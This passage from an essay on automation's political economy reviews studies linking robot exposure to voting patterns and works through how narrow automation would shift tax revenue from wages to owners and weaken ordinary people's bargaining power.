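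Trammell and Patel also expect redistribution to become easier while democracy lasts. Governments would no longer have to let people keep large rewards to encourage hard work, and many voters consider income from inherited wealth less deserved than wages. Only the second reason applies under narrow automation, because people would still have to spend years training as surgeons or engineers. Under either full or narrow automation, capital can still move abroad to avoid taxes.

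### How people vote when robots arrive

Robots have already affected how people vote. In *Political Machinery*, Frey, Berger and Chen (2018) found that support for Donald Trump in 2016 was higher in parts of the United States with greater exposure to robots. They calculate that Hillary Clinton would have won Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, and therefore the presidency, if exposure had not increased in the years before the election. Trump won each of these states by less than one percentage point, so a small effect could have changed the result.

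*Individual Vulnerability to Industrial Robot Adoption Increases Support for the Radical Right* (Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, 2021) estimated exposure to robots for individual voters in 13 western European countries between 1999 and 2015, because regional data can't show whether the people who changed their votes were the ones whose jobs were at risk. It based exposure on the job each person would probably have had before robots spread, so someone who had already left a factory job still counted as exposed. More exposed people were more likely to support radical-right parties.

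People who gain from technology also vote, so losses from automation can be politically important in some places without creating a national majority for change. Gallego, Kurer and Schöll (2022), in *Neither Left Behind nor Superstar*, studied British workers as their industries invested in computers and software. Workers with moderate or high levels of education tended to benefit, and they became more likely to vote and to support the governing party.

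Voters who blame machines for job losses may still not ask for a share of what the machines produce. *No Rage Against the Machines* (Zhang 2019) reports three survey experiments that told American workers how automation was affecting jobs. The information convinced workers that automation threatened jobs but did not change their views on welfare, immigration or trade.

### How far narrow automation weakens the bargain

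Governments could rely much less on wage taxes well before human-level AI. In the earlier rough estimate, people still do about a third of the work, output triples and the labour share falls from 53 to 17 percent. The amounts below are per $100 of today's output and assume that the government taxes wages at 30 percent and owners' income at 15 percent.

| | Today | After automation |
|---|---|---|
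| Output | $100 | $300 |
| Tax from wages | $15.90 | $15.30 |
| Tax from owners | $7.05 | $37.35 |
| Wages' share of tax revenue | 69% | 29% |

The government could stop taxing wages and still collect 1.6 times as much as today. It would look like an oil state by Drago and Laine's test. But an oil field needs few workers, while the owners' income in this example depends on the third of the work that only people can do. If those people went on strike, the government would soon lose most of its revenue as well.

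The bargaining power of technicians who are still needed wouldn't automatically protect everyone else. An autocrat could pay them well and neglect the rest of the population, much as Equatorial Guinea's ruler has done with oil money. The argument that people lose political power when they are less needed is therefore strongest for existing autocracies, where displaced people have no vote to protect them and automated surveillance already helps to prevent protests. In a democracy, someone would first have to take the vote away or make it meaningless. With narrow automation, that would still require the cooperation of many soldiers, officials and technicians, any of whom might refuse.
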